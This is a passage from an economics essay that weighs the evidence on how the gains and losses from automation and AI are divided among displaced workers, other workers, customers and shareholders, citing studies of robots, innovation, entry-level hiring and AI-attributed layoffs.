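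Dividing the change in earnings by the change in profits gives a pass-through of about 0.14 for the firm's own innovations and 0.29 for its rivals'. The losses also lasted longer than the gains. After ten years, the gain from the employer's own innovation had shrunk to 0.6%, while the loss from rivals' innovation was still 1.2%.

Green and colleagues attribute much of the difference to hiring. In a simple example, two insurers each employ 1,000 people on $60,000. One launches a better policy, takes customers from the other and hires 100 people, while the other dismisses 100. The $6 million added to the first firm's payroll all goes to new hires rather than existing staff, while the $6 million cut from the second's is all lost by people who already worked there. If the growing firm hired the 100 dismissed workers at their old pay, nobody would lose. In practice, it may hire different people,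 or pay the dismissed workers less because their experience is with a product that customers have stopped buying.

If this explanation is right, existing workers should gain relatively little when their firm expands into something new. Green and colleagues tested this by separating patents that resembled a firm's earlier ones from those that did not. The dissimilar patents raised profits by 9.3%, compared with 3.9% for the similar ones, but the pass-through to existing workers was lower, at 0.12 compared with 0.17.

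These patents cover all kinds of innovation, so the results apply only partly to automation. They are most relevant to clerks at an insurer that loses customers to a rival with cheaper software.

### Losses that stay in one place

A worker with a mortgage, a working partner and children at school may be unwilling to cross the country for a clerical job. How much she loses then depends heavily on nearby employers, and firms in the same industry often cluster and automate at about the same time.

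In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, that had many jobs in industries rapidly adopting robots, such as carmaking, with zones that had few. To separate the effect of robots from other troubles in American industry, they predicted each industry's robot use from robot adoption in the same industry in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

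Between the early 1990s and 2007, American firms added about one robot per 1,000 workers. In the average commuting zone, this reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure. The national effects were about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42%. People everywhere benefit from cheaper cars and from the profits of companies they own shares in, but the lost jobs are mostly in the places that made the cars. The national figures rely on a model of how regions trade and share profits, so they are less certain than the local ones.

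Within those places, the losses spread beyond the factories because displaced workers spend less. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment also fell in shops, construction and personal services. Each robot reduced local employment by about six people, including these indirect effects. A hairdresser who loses her job because her customers have lost theirs will not appear on any factory's layoff list, so many of the people harmed may be impossible to identify even when the losses are concentrated in one town.

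### No insurance against a pay cut

Hardly anyone can buy insurance against a fall in wages, although workers could in principle share this risk much as homeowners share the risk of fire. If one clerk in 100 will lose $30,000 next year and nobody knows which, each could pay $300 into a fund that would cover the loss in full. But workers who expected a layoff would be the most eager to join, and people with cover might not look as hard for a well-paid job. When software spreads through a whole industry, the claims would also arrive together. Workers can't diversify as investors do either, because a worker can't hold a small part of 500 jobs.

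A few workers bear much of the loss. Green and colleagues found that a rise in competitors' innovation lowered earnings growth by 0.8 percentage points for the median worker but by 2.2 points at the fifth percentile. They argue that a cautious worker is considerably worse off with a 1 percentage point increase in the risk of losing half her earnings than with a certain loss of 0.5%, although the average loss is the same.

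Well-paid workers often have the most to lose. Competitors' innovation lowered the earnings of the top 5% of earners in an industry by 4%, compared with 1.2% for the average worker. In Green and colleagues' model, high earners would give up several percent of their yearly consumption to avoid a subsidy that helps new firms displace old ones. Lower-paid workers often benefit from the subsidy because it gives them more chances to move to better jobs.

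### Winners and losers at Dutch robot users

In *Robots and Workers* (2025), Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen followed Dutch industrial workers from 2009 to 2020 and compared those doing work robots can do, such as routine blue-collar jobs, with everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay was 5.3% lower for the routine blue-collar workers and 3.5% higher for their colleagues.

About half of this arose because these firms already employed people with high earning potential in the jobs robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues tracked the same individuals over time, pay fell by about 1% for the exposed workers and rose by 1.5% for the others. The estimate of the 1% fall is too imprecise to rule out no change. The estimated gap of about 2.3% that opened between the two groups within a firm is more reliable.

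The firms that bought robots grew, producing about 15% more and using 4% more hours of labour than similar firms without them. But when robot use among the other firms in an industry rose by one standard deviation, hours worked at a firm without robots fell by 6%. At the firms without robots, workers whose tasks robots could do lost about 4.6% of their income relative to their colleagues. The colleagues' hourly pay rose by about 3%, presumably because the firms with robots wanted to hire people like them. A welder and an engineer can therefore fare very differently even at a firm that has never bought a robot.

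Exposed workers at the Dutch firms that automated lost little compared with Americans who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect on whether existing workers stayed employed. They suggest that Dutch law may be part of the reason, since it allows dismissal only on limited grounds. If a firm can't easily dismiss a few people, it may instead hold down pay or reduce hours for many.

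### German workers who kept their jobs

Germany provides the best evidence that automation need not impose heavy losses on the people whose tasks it takes over. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) covers 1994 to 2014, when German industry used far more robots per worker than American industry did. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay with their employer. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, in better-paid, less routine occupations. The plants adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

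Robots hardly changed the average earnings of exposed workers, because gains for people who stayed at their plant offset significant losses for those who had to leave their plant, their industry or manufacturing altogether. Some of this gap may exist because employers kept their most capable workers. Even so, the gap suggests that the harm comes mainly from losing an employer, and that workers who lose only their old tasks can do well.

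Institutions may explain why so many Germans stayed. Dauth and colleagues found that the loss of manufacturing jobs was concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Their 2018 slides, *Adjusting to Robots*, also list retraining within firms and the legal costs of dismissal. These legal costs can make retraining a worker cheaper than replacing her. Suppose the insurer can fill each of 100 customer service vacancies by retraining a clerk for $20,000 or by hiring an outsider who needs no training. Hiring the outsider is cheaper if dismissing the clerk is free, but if dismissal costs $30,000, the insurer will retrain the clerk, who keeps her pay, and the outsider will have to look elsewhere. Retraining protects the clerk only if the firm has other jobs to offer.

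Works councils also seem to help. Employees elect them at their workplace, and German law gives the councils a say in many of the employer's decisions. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) found that when plants adopted robots, existing workers were less likely to leave if the plant had a works council. The councils also prevented wage and earnings losses among the workers most prone to automation. ZEW, the research institute that published the study, said in its announcement *Technologisation* that workers aged 55 and over benefited most from staying on.

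The councils did not hold back the use of robots. Plants with councils trained more of their staff and became more productive afterwards, although they may already have been better run. Councils protected workers less where firms had difficulty recruiting, probably because those firms wanted to keep their workers anyway.

Other workers bore some of the cost. Findeisen and colleagues report that works councils limited the earnings gains of employees outside production, who would otherwise have gained most from the robots. People outside the firm can lose too. *Unions and Automation Risk*, a study of individual workplaces, found that automation can lead firms to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this effect.

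## How the gains are divided among consumers, shareholders and other workers

The example assumed that the insurer's $20 million saving was split evenly between its customers and shareholders. In practice, the split depends mainly on how much competition a firm faces and how quickly its rivals can buy the same technology. Some of the gain may also go to workers, though often not to the ones whose tasks the firm automated.

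### How competition affects prices

Suppose the insurer has many rivals selling identical policies. Competition keeps premiums close to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. If the software lowers every insurer's marginal cost by $2 a year, a firm that keeps its old premium will lose customers to firms that charge less, and premiums will soon fall by the full $2. If only one insurer has the software, premiums hardly change because they still depend on its rivals' costs. That insurer can match its rivals' premiums and keep the $2 until they lower their costs too.

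Customers get a smaller share of the saving if expanding raises firms' other costs. Their share is then S/(S + D), where S and D are the percentage changes in the amounts supplied and demanded when the price changes by 1%. If S is 3 and D is 1, customers get three-quarters of the saving.

Even a monopolist passes on part of a saving, because lower costs make it worth attracting more customers. Suppose it faces linear demand, P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q the number of policies sold, and each policy costs c to provide. Its profit is

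(P − c)Q = (a − bQ − c)Q

which is highest when Q = (a − c)/2b. Putting that back into the demand equation gives

P = (a + c)/2

A $2 fall in c therefore lowers the price by $1, a pass-through of one half.

Customers get less than half of the total gain, even though the price falls by half of the cost saving. If a = $100, b = $1 and the cost falls from $40 to $30, the price falls from $70 to $65 and sales rise from 30 policies to 35. Profit rises by $325, while customers gain only $162.50, because the monopolist also earns a margin on the extra policies. The insurer example left out such extra sales.

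With some other demand curves, a firm with market power may pass on more than its whole saving per unit and still make more profit, because it sells more. For example, if a 1% price rise always loses a firm 4% of its sales, its most profitable price is a third above marginal cost, so it will respond to a $3 fall in marginal cost by cutting its price by $4.

How much premiums fall also depends on how the software company charges. The clerks cost the insurer $3 per customer. If the software costs $1 per customer, marginal cost falls by $2, and a monopolist with linear demand cuts premiums by $1. If the software company charges a flat $10 million licence fee, marginal cost falls by $3 and the monopolist cuts premiums by $1.50. But if the insurer would have employed the same 500 clerks however many policies it sold, dismissing them doesn't change marginal cost, and a monopolist has no reason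 to cut premiums.

Workers get part of a saving if they can bargain for it, or if the firm has to compete for people with scarce skills. Green and colleagues estimate that, in the United States, a firm's existing staff gained little from its innovations compared with its owners, which suggests that bargaining gets workers only a small share.

### Prices and jobs at French manufacturers

French manufacturers that invested in modern equipment between 1995 and 2017 charged lower prices, made higher profits and employed more people, according to *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023). Firms often invest because demand for their products is growing, which would raise employment anyway. Aghion and colleagues therefore compared firms that imported machines from foreign suppliers that later became more productive with firms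 whose suppliers did not. A more productive supplier gives a firm a reason to automate that is unrelated to demand for the firm's own products.

By this method, a firm that automated 10% more employed about 3.7% more people, and its profits rose by 8 to 11%. Hourly wages did not detectably change. Competitors employed fewer people.

The evidence on prices is weaker. Industries that increased their equipment by 10% had producer prices 1 to 2% lower, but Aghion and colleagues had too little data to estimate this effect with the supplier method. The result is a correlation, and something else that made factories more efficient at the same time could explain part of it. Producer prices are also what factories charge, so wholesalers or retailers may not have passed the full reduction on to shoppers.

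As a rough example, suppose a firm with sales of €100 million and profits of €10 million adds 10% to its equipment. If its prices then fall by 1% and its profits rise by 8 to 11%, its existing customers save €1 million and its owners gain €0.8 to €1.1 million, which is close to an even split. If its profits were €5 million to begin with, customers would gain about twice as much as owners. The price and profit estimates come from different methods, so this gives only an idea of the scale.

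Some of the additional jobs displaced workers abroad. Across whole industries, employment clearly rose with investment only where French firms faced strong competition from imports. In other industries, firms that automated won customers mostly from other French firms.

In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2020) used French data from 1994 to 2013 and found that robots reduced employment. They identified robot users from customs records, which list industrial robots separately. Firms that imported robots had usually been growing beforehand, so a simple comparison with other firms made robots appear to increase employment. Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore measured each firm's initial exposure to robots by multiplying the share of its workers in jobs robots could do by its industry's suitability for robots.

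In their November 2023 draft, Bonfiglioli and colleagues estimate that a rise in an industry's suitability for robots from a fairly low to a fairly high level reduced employment at firms with many replaceable workers by 0.36 percentage points a year more than at firms with few.

Much of the disagreement over jobs probably comes from what each team counted as automation. Aghion and colleagues included many kinds of industrial equipment, and a better machine tool may make its operator more productive without replacing her. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues added other machinery for lifting, handling and welding to their measure, the estimated job loss halved and was no longer statistically significant. But it did not become a gain, so the choice of machines may not fully explain the disagreement.

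The methods also compare different firms. Aghion and colleagues' supplier method covers only firms that already imported machines. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' exposure measure covers firms that never imported a robot, and the estimated job losses were just as large among those firms. Some of them may have bought robots within France, but the measure may also pick up other reasons why firms with many manual workers were shrinking.

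Bonfiglioli and colleagues did not estimate the effect on prices directly. They reasoned that firms would have sold more if they had passed on their savings, but sales did not rise significantly. In 2020 they concluded that customers may not have received the full saving and that markups, the ratio of price to marginal cost, must have risen. In the 2023 draft they wrote only that higher productivity need not always mean lower prices relative to competitors. The abstract of the article published in 2024 doesn't mention prices.

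Customers can gain from a price cut even if a firm's sales don't change. Sales are price multiplied by quantity, so a 5% price cut that brings in about 5% more orders leaves sales roughly the same. The estimated effect of using robots on sales was positive but imprecise. It was larger in industries where customers switch easily between products, as one would expect if robot users had cut their prices.

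Together, the French results suggest that customers got some of the saving. They don't give a pass-through rate, because that would require knowing how far both marginal cost and prices fell.

### Markups at leading firms

Automation seems to widen the gap between an industry's strongest firms and the rest. Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, studied manufacturers in six European countries from 2004 to 2013. As an industry installed more robots, markups rose at the 10% of firms where they were already highest and fell at firms with middling or low markups. Workers' share of the industry's income also fell, because sales moved to highly productive firms that spent a smaller share of revenue on wages. Südekum and colleagues knew how many robots each industry had but not which firms owned them, so they could only infer that the leading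 firms were the ones automating.

A firm's markup can rise even as its price falls. If its marginal cost falls from €60 to €50 and it cuts its price from €90 to €85, its markup rises from 1.5 to 1.7 while its customers save €5. The lower markups at weaker firms may also benefit customers, if those firms had to cut prices to compete.

*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2023) found that robots raised the largest US manufacturers' share of sales but had little effect on their share of employment. When robot use in an industry rose by one standard deviation, the top 1% of firms' share of its sales rose by about 10 percentage points. Firooz and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cost of automating, which large firms can spread over more output. In their model, the trend could reverse if robots become cheap enough for medium-sized firms to buy them and win back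 some of the market.

Over several decades, consumers may get nearly all the gains from new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. As competitors copy most innovations, the extra profit disappears.

Nordhaus's estimate is compatible with firms passing on little of their savings in the early years. Suppose the insurer keeps its entire $20 million annual saving for two years, after which rivals catch up and customers receive all of it permanently. At an interest rate of 5%, the saving is worth $400 million today, of which the insurer keeps about $37 million, or 9%. Nordhaus's estimate covers all kinds of innovation, so automation could differ. Customers' eventual gains also do little to help a displaced clerk, whose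 losses start at once.

### Gains and losses among workers

In Denmark, robots seem to have brought small gains to nearly all workers and much larger losses to a small group. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked records of workers, firms and robot purchases from 1995 to 2015. When a manufacturer adopted robots, its output rose 20% and its total wage bill rose 8%. But it spent 20% less on production workers such as welders and assemblers, and more on technicians, engineers and researchers.

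Humlum built these results into a model of the whole Danish economy, in which firms choose when to buy robots and workers choose whether to change occupation. He then compared the model with a version without robots.

| Workers | Effect of robots on real wages |
|---|---|
| Production workers in manufacturing | −5.4% |
| Technical workers in manufacturing | +3.3% |
| Other groups | +0.4% to +1.3% |
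| Average | +0.8% |

Production workers in manufacturing make up about 3% of Danish employment. They lose between 0 and 6% of their earnings over their remaining working lives, while about 95% of workers gain between 0.7 and 1.1%. This is probably the clearest evidence that a small group bears the losses while the gains are spread widely, although the contrast is much smaller than the one between the insurer's clerks and its customers.

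Older production workers lose the most. They have more job-specific skills, find it harder to switch occupations and have fewer years left to benefit from switching. For younger workers, the chance of moving into better-paid technical work makes up for much of the fall in production wages. When workers leave for other occupations, those who stay also benefit, because fewer people compete for the remaining production jobs. Without this movement, production workers' real wages would have fallen by about 40%.

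The model may understate the harm to individuals because everyone in it who leaves an occupation goes straight into another. The estimates therefore leave out time without work, which accounted for much of the income lost by workers at Dutch firms that automated. Workers in the model also spend everything they earn and own no shares, so the results show how robots affected pay but not who received the profits.

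Other workers nearby may gain as well. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) report in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* that employment and wages were higher in French areas whose manufacturers invested more in modern equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the opposite in American areas with many robots. The broader French measure of equipment may again explain part of the difference, along with French manufacturers' greater exposure to foreign competition.

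### Who owns the shares

Many people own shares, but a small minority of shareholders own most of them. In the Federal Reserve's latest wealth survey, the typical holding among families who own shares directly is $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Many more families own shares through retirement accounts. In the 2022 survey, 58% of American families owned shares directly or indirectly.

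The amounts held are far more unequal. In the first quarter of 2026, the wealthiest tenth of households held about 87% of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households own outside retirement accounts. According to the Federal Reserve, the next 40% held 11.6%, down from 17.2% in 1989, and the bottom half held 1.1%. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (Liverance, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for the top tenth, 88%.

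The table divides the insurer's $10 million of extra profit among households, assuming they own its shares in the same proportions as all American shares. The percentages are for the third quarter of 2025 and come partly from the dollar holdings that the Federal Reserve publishes for the top 1%, the next 9% and the top 0.1%.

| Households, by wealth | Share of equities | Part of the $10 million | Holding per household, relative to the average |
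|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 23.6% | $2.36 million | 236 times |
| Next 0.9% | 26.6% | $2.66 million | 30 times |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | $3.71 million | 4 times |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $1.16 million | 0.3 times |
| Bottom 50% | 1.1% | $0.11 million | 0.02 times |

Although the gains to shareholders would be spread across many owners, the top 1% would receive about half of the money. An average household in the top 0.1% would gain more than 10,000 times as much as an average household in the bottom half. One clerk's loss exceeds one customer's gain by a ratio of the same order of magnitude.

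These figures probably overstate how concentrated ownership of a large listed insurer is. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in privately held corporations as well as listed ones, and a private company often belongs to a single rich family. The figures also leave out foreign investors and the shares that pension funds hold.

Pension savings are spread much more evenly than directly held equities. The "next 0.9%" in the table own 26.6% of these equities but only 10.6% of the money in defined-contribution pensions and 5.0% of that in defined-benefit pensions, according to Federal Reserve data. In defined-contribution plans, such as American 401(k)s, savers bear the gains and losses on their own investments, so higher profits do reach them. But a defined-benefit plan promises a set pension whatever happens to share prices. If its investments do well, the main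 beneficiary is usually the employer, which can pay less into the fund, or the taxpayer if the employer is a public body.

Owning some shares makes up for little of the pay a worker loses when her job is cut. If automation raised profits enough to lift all share prices by 10%, a laid-off clerk with $30,000 in shares would gain $3,000 once but lose $20,000 a year in pay.

### What happens to share prices when firms announce layoffs

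Shareholders can receive much of their gain on the day investors learn about it. If the insurer's profit rises permanently by $10 million a year and investors want a 5% return, the company becomes worth $200 million more, or $2 a share. That increase goes to whoever owns the shares when the news comes out. Someone who buys a share the next day pays $2 more for it, so they gain nothing from the saving.

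Researchers can estimate shareholders' gains with an event study of share prices. They predict how a company's shares would have moved on the day of an announcement, given what the whole market did, and subtract the prediction from the actual change. For example, if the market rises by 1% and a company whose shares usually move in line with it rises by 3%, they attribute the extra 2 percentage points to the announcement, provided there is no other news.

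Share price reactions to layoff announcements are hard to interpret because layoffs lower costs, which is good for profits, but may also be a sign that the firm's sales are falling. Farber and Hallock, in *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (2009), examined announcements by large American firms between 1970 and 1999. Share prices tended to fall on the news, though less so in later years. A fall doesn't prove that the layoffs destroyed value, since they may have been the best response to bad news that investors had not yet heard.

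The same problem applies to layoffs that firms attribute to AI. Executives who care about the share price have a reason to mention AI even when weak sales are the main cause, because it suggests that the firm can do the same work with fewer people, whereas blaming the economy suggests that it has less work to do. Investors may not believe the explanation, and the share price may already reflect the saving if they expected the firm to automate.

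### How automation raises the return on wealth

Automation can benefit wealthy people even if they own no shares in the firms that automate. Firms need more capital when they replace workers with machines and software, and this can raise the return that savers earn. In standard growth models, the increase is temporary because a higher return leads people to save more until the return falls back to its original level. In these models, workers then get the long-run gains through higher wages.

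Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that the return stays higher because fortunes don't last. Owners die, heirs spend their inheritance and businesses fail, so somebody always has to build up wealth again from nothing. People will only maintain a larger total stock of capital under these conditions if saving pays better. In the basic version of their model,

r − ρ = pσα

Here r is the return on wealth, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. In the standard model, the return on wealth equals ρ. The chance of losing a fortune in any year is p, σ measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time, and α is capital's share of national income after depreciation.

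Automation raises α. If p is 4% and σ is 2, an increase in α from 20% to 25% raises the gap between r and ρ from 1.6 to 2 percentage points. This increase applies to all wealth every year, so fortunes that survive grow faster. Capital also remains more expensive than in the standard model, so firms invest less. Output and wages then grow less, and some workers' pay can fall even in the long run.

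Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on American wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on safe government bonds have fallen. In their simulation of the automation of routine jobs over the same period, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle, while capital income grows at the top. The average income of the top 0.1% rises from roughly 3.5 to 4.5 times that of the top 1%, about three-quarters of the increase in top inequality that other economists have measured.

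The simulation probably overstates how much automation has increased inequality. Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation that would explain the whole fall in workers' share of national income since 1980. If trade, weaker unions or rising market power caused part of that fall, automation explains less of the rise in inequality.

The effect is larger when people hold more of their wealth in assets whose returns automation raises. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026)). Owners could therefore also lose heavily if AI doesn't produce the profits investors expect.

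### Why cheaper goods rarely make up for a lost wage

Customers who spend more gain more from lower prices. The top 10% of American earners made nearly half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, CBS News reported. If every price fell by 1%, the average household in that group would save about nine times as much as the average household outside it. Poorer households might still gain as much relative to their income, because they spend a larger part of it. How the gains are divided also depends on which products get cheaper. A $1 cut in everyone's insurance premium saves rich and poor customers the same amount, whereas cheaper business software helps households only if the firms that use it cut their own prices.

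Lower prices do little to make up for displaced workers' lost pay. A clerk whose pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 could buy as much as before only if the prices of everything she buys fell by a third. A 1% fall in all prices would save her about $400, compared with the $20,000 she lost. Even a large fall in the price of one service would help her little if she spends most of her pay on rent, food and childcare.

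If automation lowered everyone's wages by 2% and all prices by 3%, every worker could buy more with their pay. A displaced worker would benefit from the same 3% fall in prices, but her own pay may have fallen by a quarter or more, leaving her worse off.

Humlum's Danish results already account for cheaper goods, because he measured real wages, which adjust for prices. Production workers still lost 5.4% after benefiting from lower prices and after some of their colleagues had moved to other occupations.

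## Losses that fall on people nobody can name

Researchers could follow the jobs of the Danish production workers who lost pay to robots, but automation can also harm people who appear in no firm's records, such as applicants for jobs that no longer exist. Businesses lose sales when displaced workers spend less, and governments pay more in benefits and collect less tax.

A loss can be large even when nobody can name the people who bear it. Suppose the insurer used to hire 50 school-leavers a year from 400 applicants, and now hires 10. Each applicant's chance of a job falls from 12.5% to 2.5%. If the job pays $20,000 a year more than the alternatives, the average applicant is $2,000 a year worse off, but no applicant loses that amount. Forty people lose $20,000 a year each, as much as a dismissed clerk, and the other 360 lose nothing, but nobody can tell who the 40 are.

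### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026 for firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could perform or speed up, and divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

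Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If young employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. There were 89, or 19% fewer. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

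Almost all of the change came through hiring. After 2022, young workers in both the most and least exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but firms' hiring of young people fell further in the most exposed ones. Base pay hardly changed, even for new recruits. German manufacturers adjusted to robots in much the same way, keeping existing workers and hiring fewer young people.

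The 19% figure compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of them are out of work. Someone who can't find a job as a programmer and becomes a care assistant widens the gap by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, although it grew in every older age group. Payroll records can't show what happened to people the firms never hired, so the size of each person's loss is unknown.

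Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of the first version blamed remote work, higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares how young workers' employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

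| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference and remote work explains little. Education may explain half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. How much should be attributed to education depends on why graduates' occupations have done badly. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. But graduates may also have had separate problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. A similar gap exists in occupations where few workers have degrees, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

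The way people use AI in each occupation provides some evidence that AI is a cause of the fall in young workers' employment. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly used Claude as an aid. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

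However, some of the decline began before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 or so left the most exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed.

The gap is also far smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey and 13.2 points in the ADP records. The survey estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarizing their revised results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The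 ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The national number of people who missed out on a job could therefore be much lower than the 19% gap suggests.

### Little sign of an effect in Denmark and Norway

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danish firms using AI had not cut junior hiring first. If AI let firms manage with fewer junior staff, those firms should have done so. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, accountancy and customer support, across 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

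Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours among people who used chatbots with changes among similar people who didn't. The estimated effects were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Those workplaces didn't hire fewer young people or lose more of them.

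The Danish comparison is the best evidence against blaming AI for weak entry-level hiring, but it could miss part of any effect AI has. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, so the two groups of workplaces differed less than their policies suggest. Some firms may also stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they can't show whether anything changed in Denmark as the American gap widened from 15% to 19%.

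In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than double the EU average of 15%. Using three methods, Norwegian researchers also found only a slight, statistically insignificant tendency for early-career workers to do worse, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026). By contrast, SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites studies that found lower hiring of exposed young workers in both the United States and Britain.

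AI probably accounts for some of the missing entry-level jobs at large American firms, perhaps less than half. The evidence is too mixed to estimate how many people are affected nationwide, let alone in other rich countries.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 announced layoffs in the United States that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses most of the losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

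Goldman's economists have also modeled AI's overall effect on employment in the industries it affects. In June 2026 they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the average rate of announced layoffs. The comparison is loose because announced layoffs vary widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May, about 40% of all the cuts employers announced that month, then 1,265 in October. One company's decision can change the count substantially. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary.

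Companies may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to please investors, but they may also describe a change in spending as a change in technology. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for the jobs being cut was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. If a company dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centres, it can truthfully say that AI led to the layoffs, even though no software does what those people did. They lose just as much as workers whose jobs were automated, but automation hasn't displaced them in the strict sense.

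A company may also understate AI's role to avoid alarming its remaining staff or attracting the attention of unions and legislators. Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that Goldman's Briggs found firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In a recession, a firm can blame the economy for cuts that software made possible two years earlier. And if a firm loses customers to a rival that automated, its managers will probably report falling sales and may not know that the rival's automation was the cause.

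Because the errors run in both directions, the true number of jobs AI has eliminated could be higher or lower than 208,000. Goldman's other evidence suggests that the effects remain limited but are spreading. In August its researchers described them as confined to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October a Goldman memo reported signs of them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

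### Sales lost at other firms

When dismissed clerks spend less, other businesses lose income, and the insurer has no reason to take this into account. Economists call this a demand externality. Customers have less to spend in total, unlike when a rival loses sales to a cheaper insurer. Job losses in shops and personal services in American areas with many robots suggest that the effect can be large within one town.

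Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that it could also lead a whole industry to automate so much that the firms' owners lose money. They model N identical firms, in which each worker performs one task. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that a displaced worker recovers from a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products.

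In one illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. If AI replaces a clerk earning $60,000, her employer pays $18,000 for the AI and saves $42,000, or 0.70 of her wage (s). Her income falls by $42,000, so she spends $21,000 less on the industry's products, or 0.35 of her wage (ℓ). If four firms share the industry's sales equally, her employer loses $5,250 of those sales and its three rivals lose the other $15,750.

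Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to integrate. If a firm automates a fraction α of its tasks, the integration cost per task it started with is kα²/2, so k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Per original task, automation changes the firm's profit by

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

Here ᾱ is the average fraction automated across all the firms. When one firm raises its own α by a percentage point, the average rises by only 1/N of a point. The firm's gain from automating slightly more is therefore s − ℓ/N − kα, and it continues until this reaches zero, at

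α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together, the average would rise by the same amount as each firm's α. They would bear the whole of ℓ between them and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k

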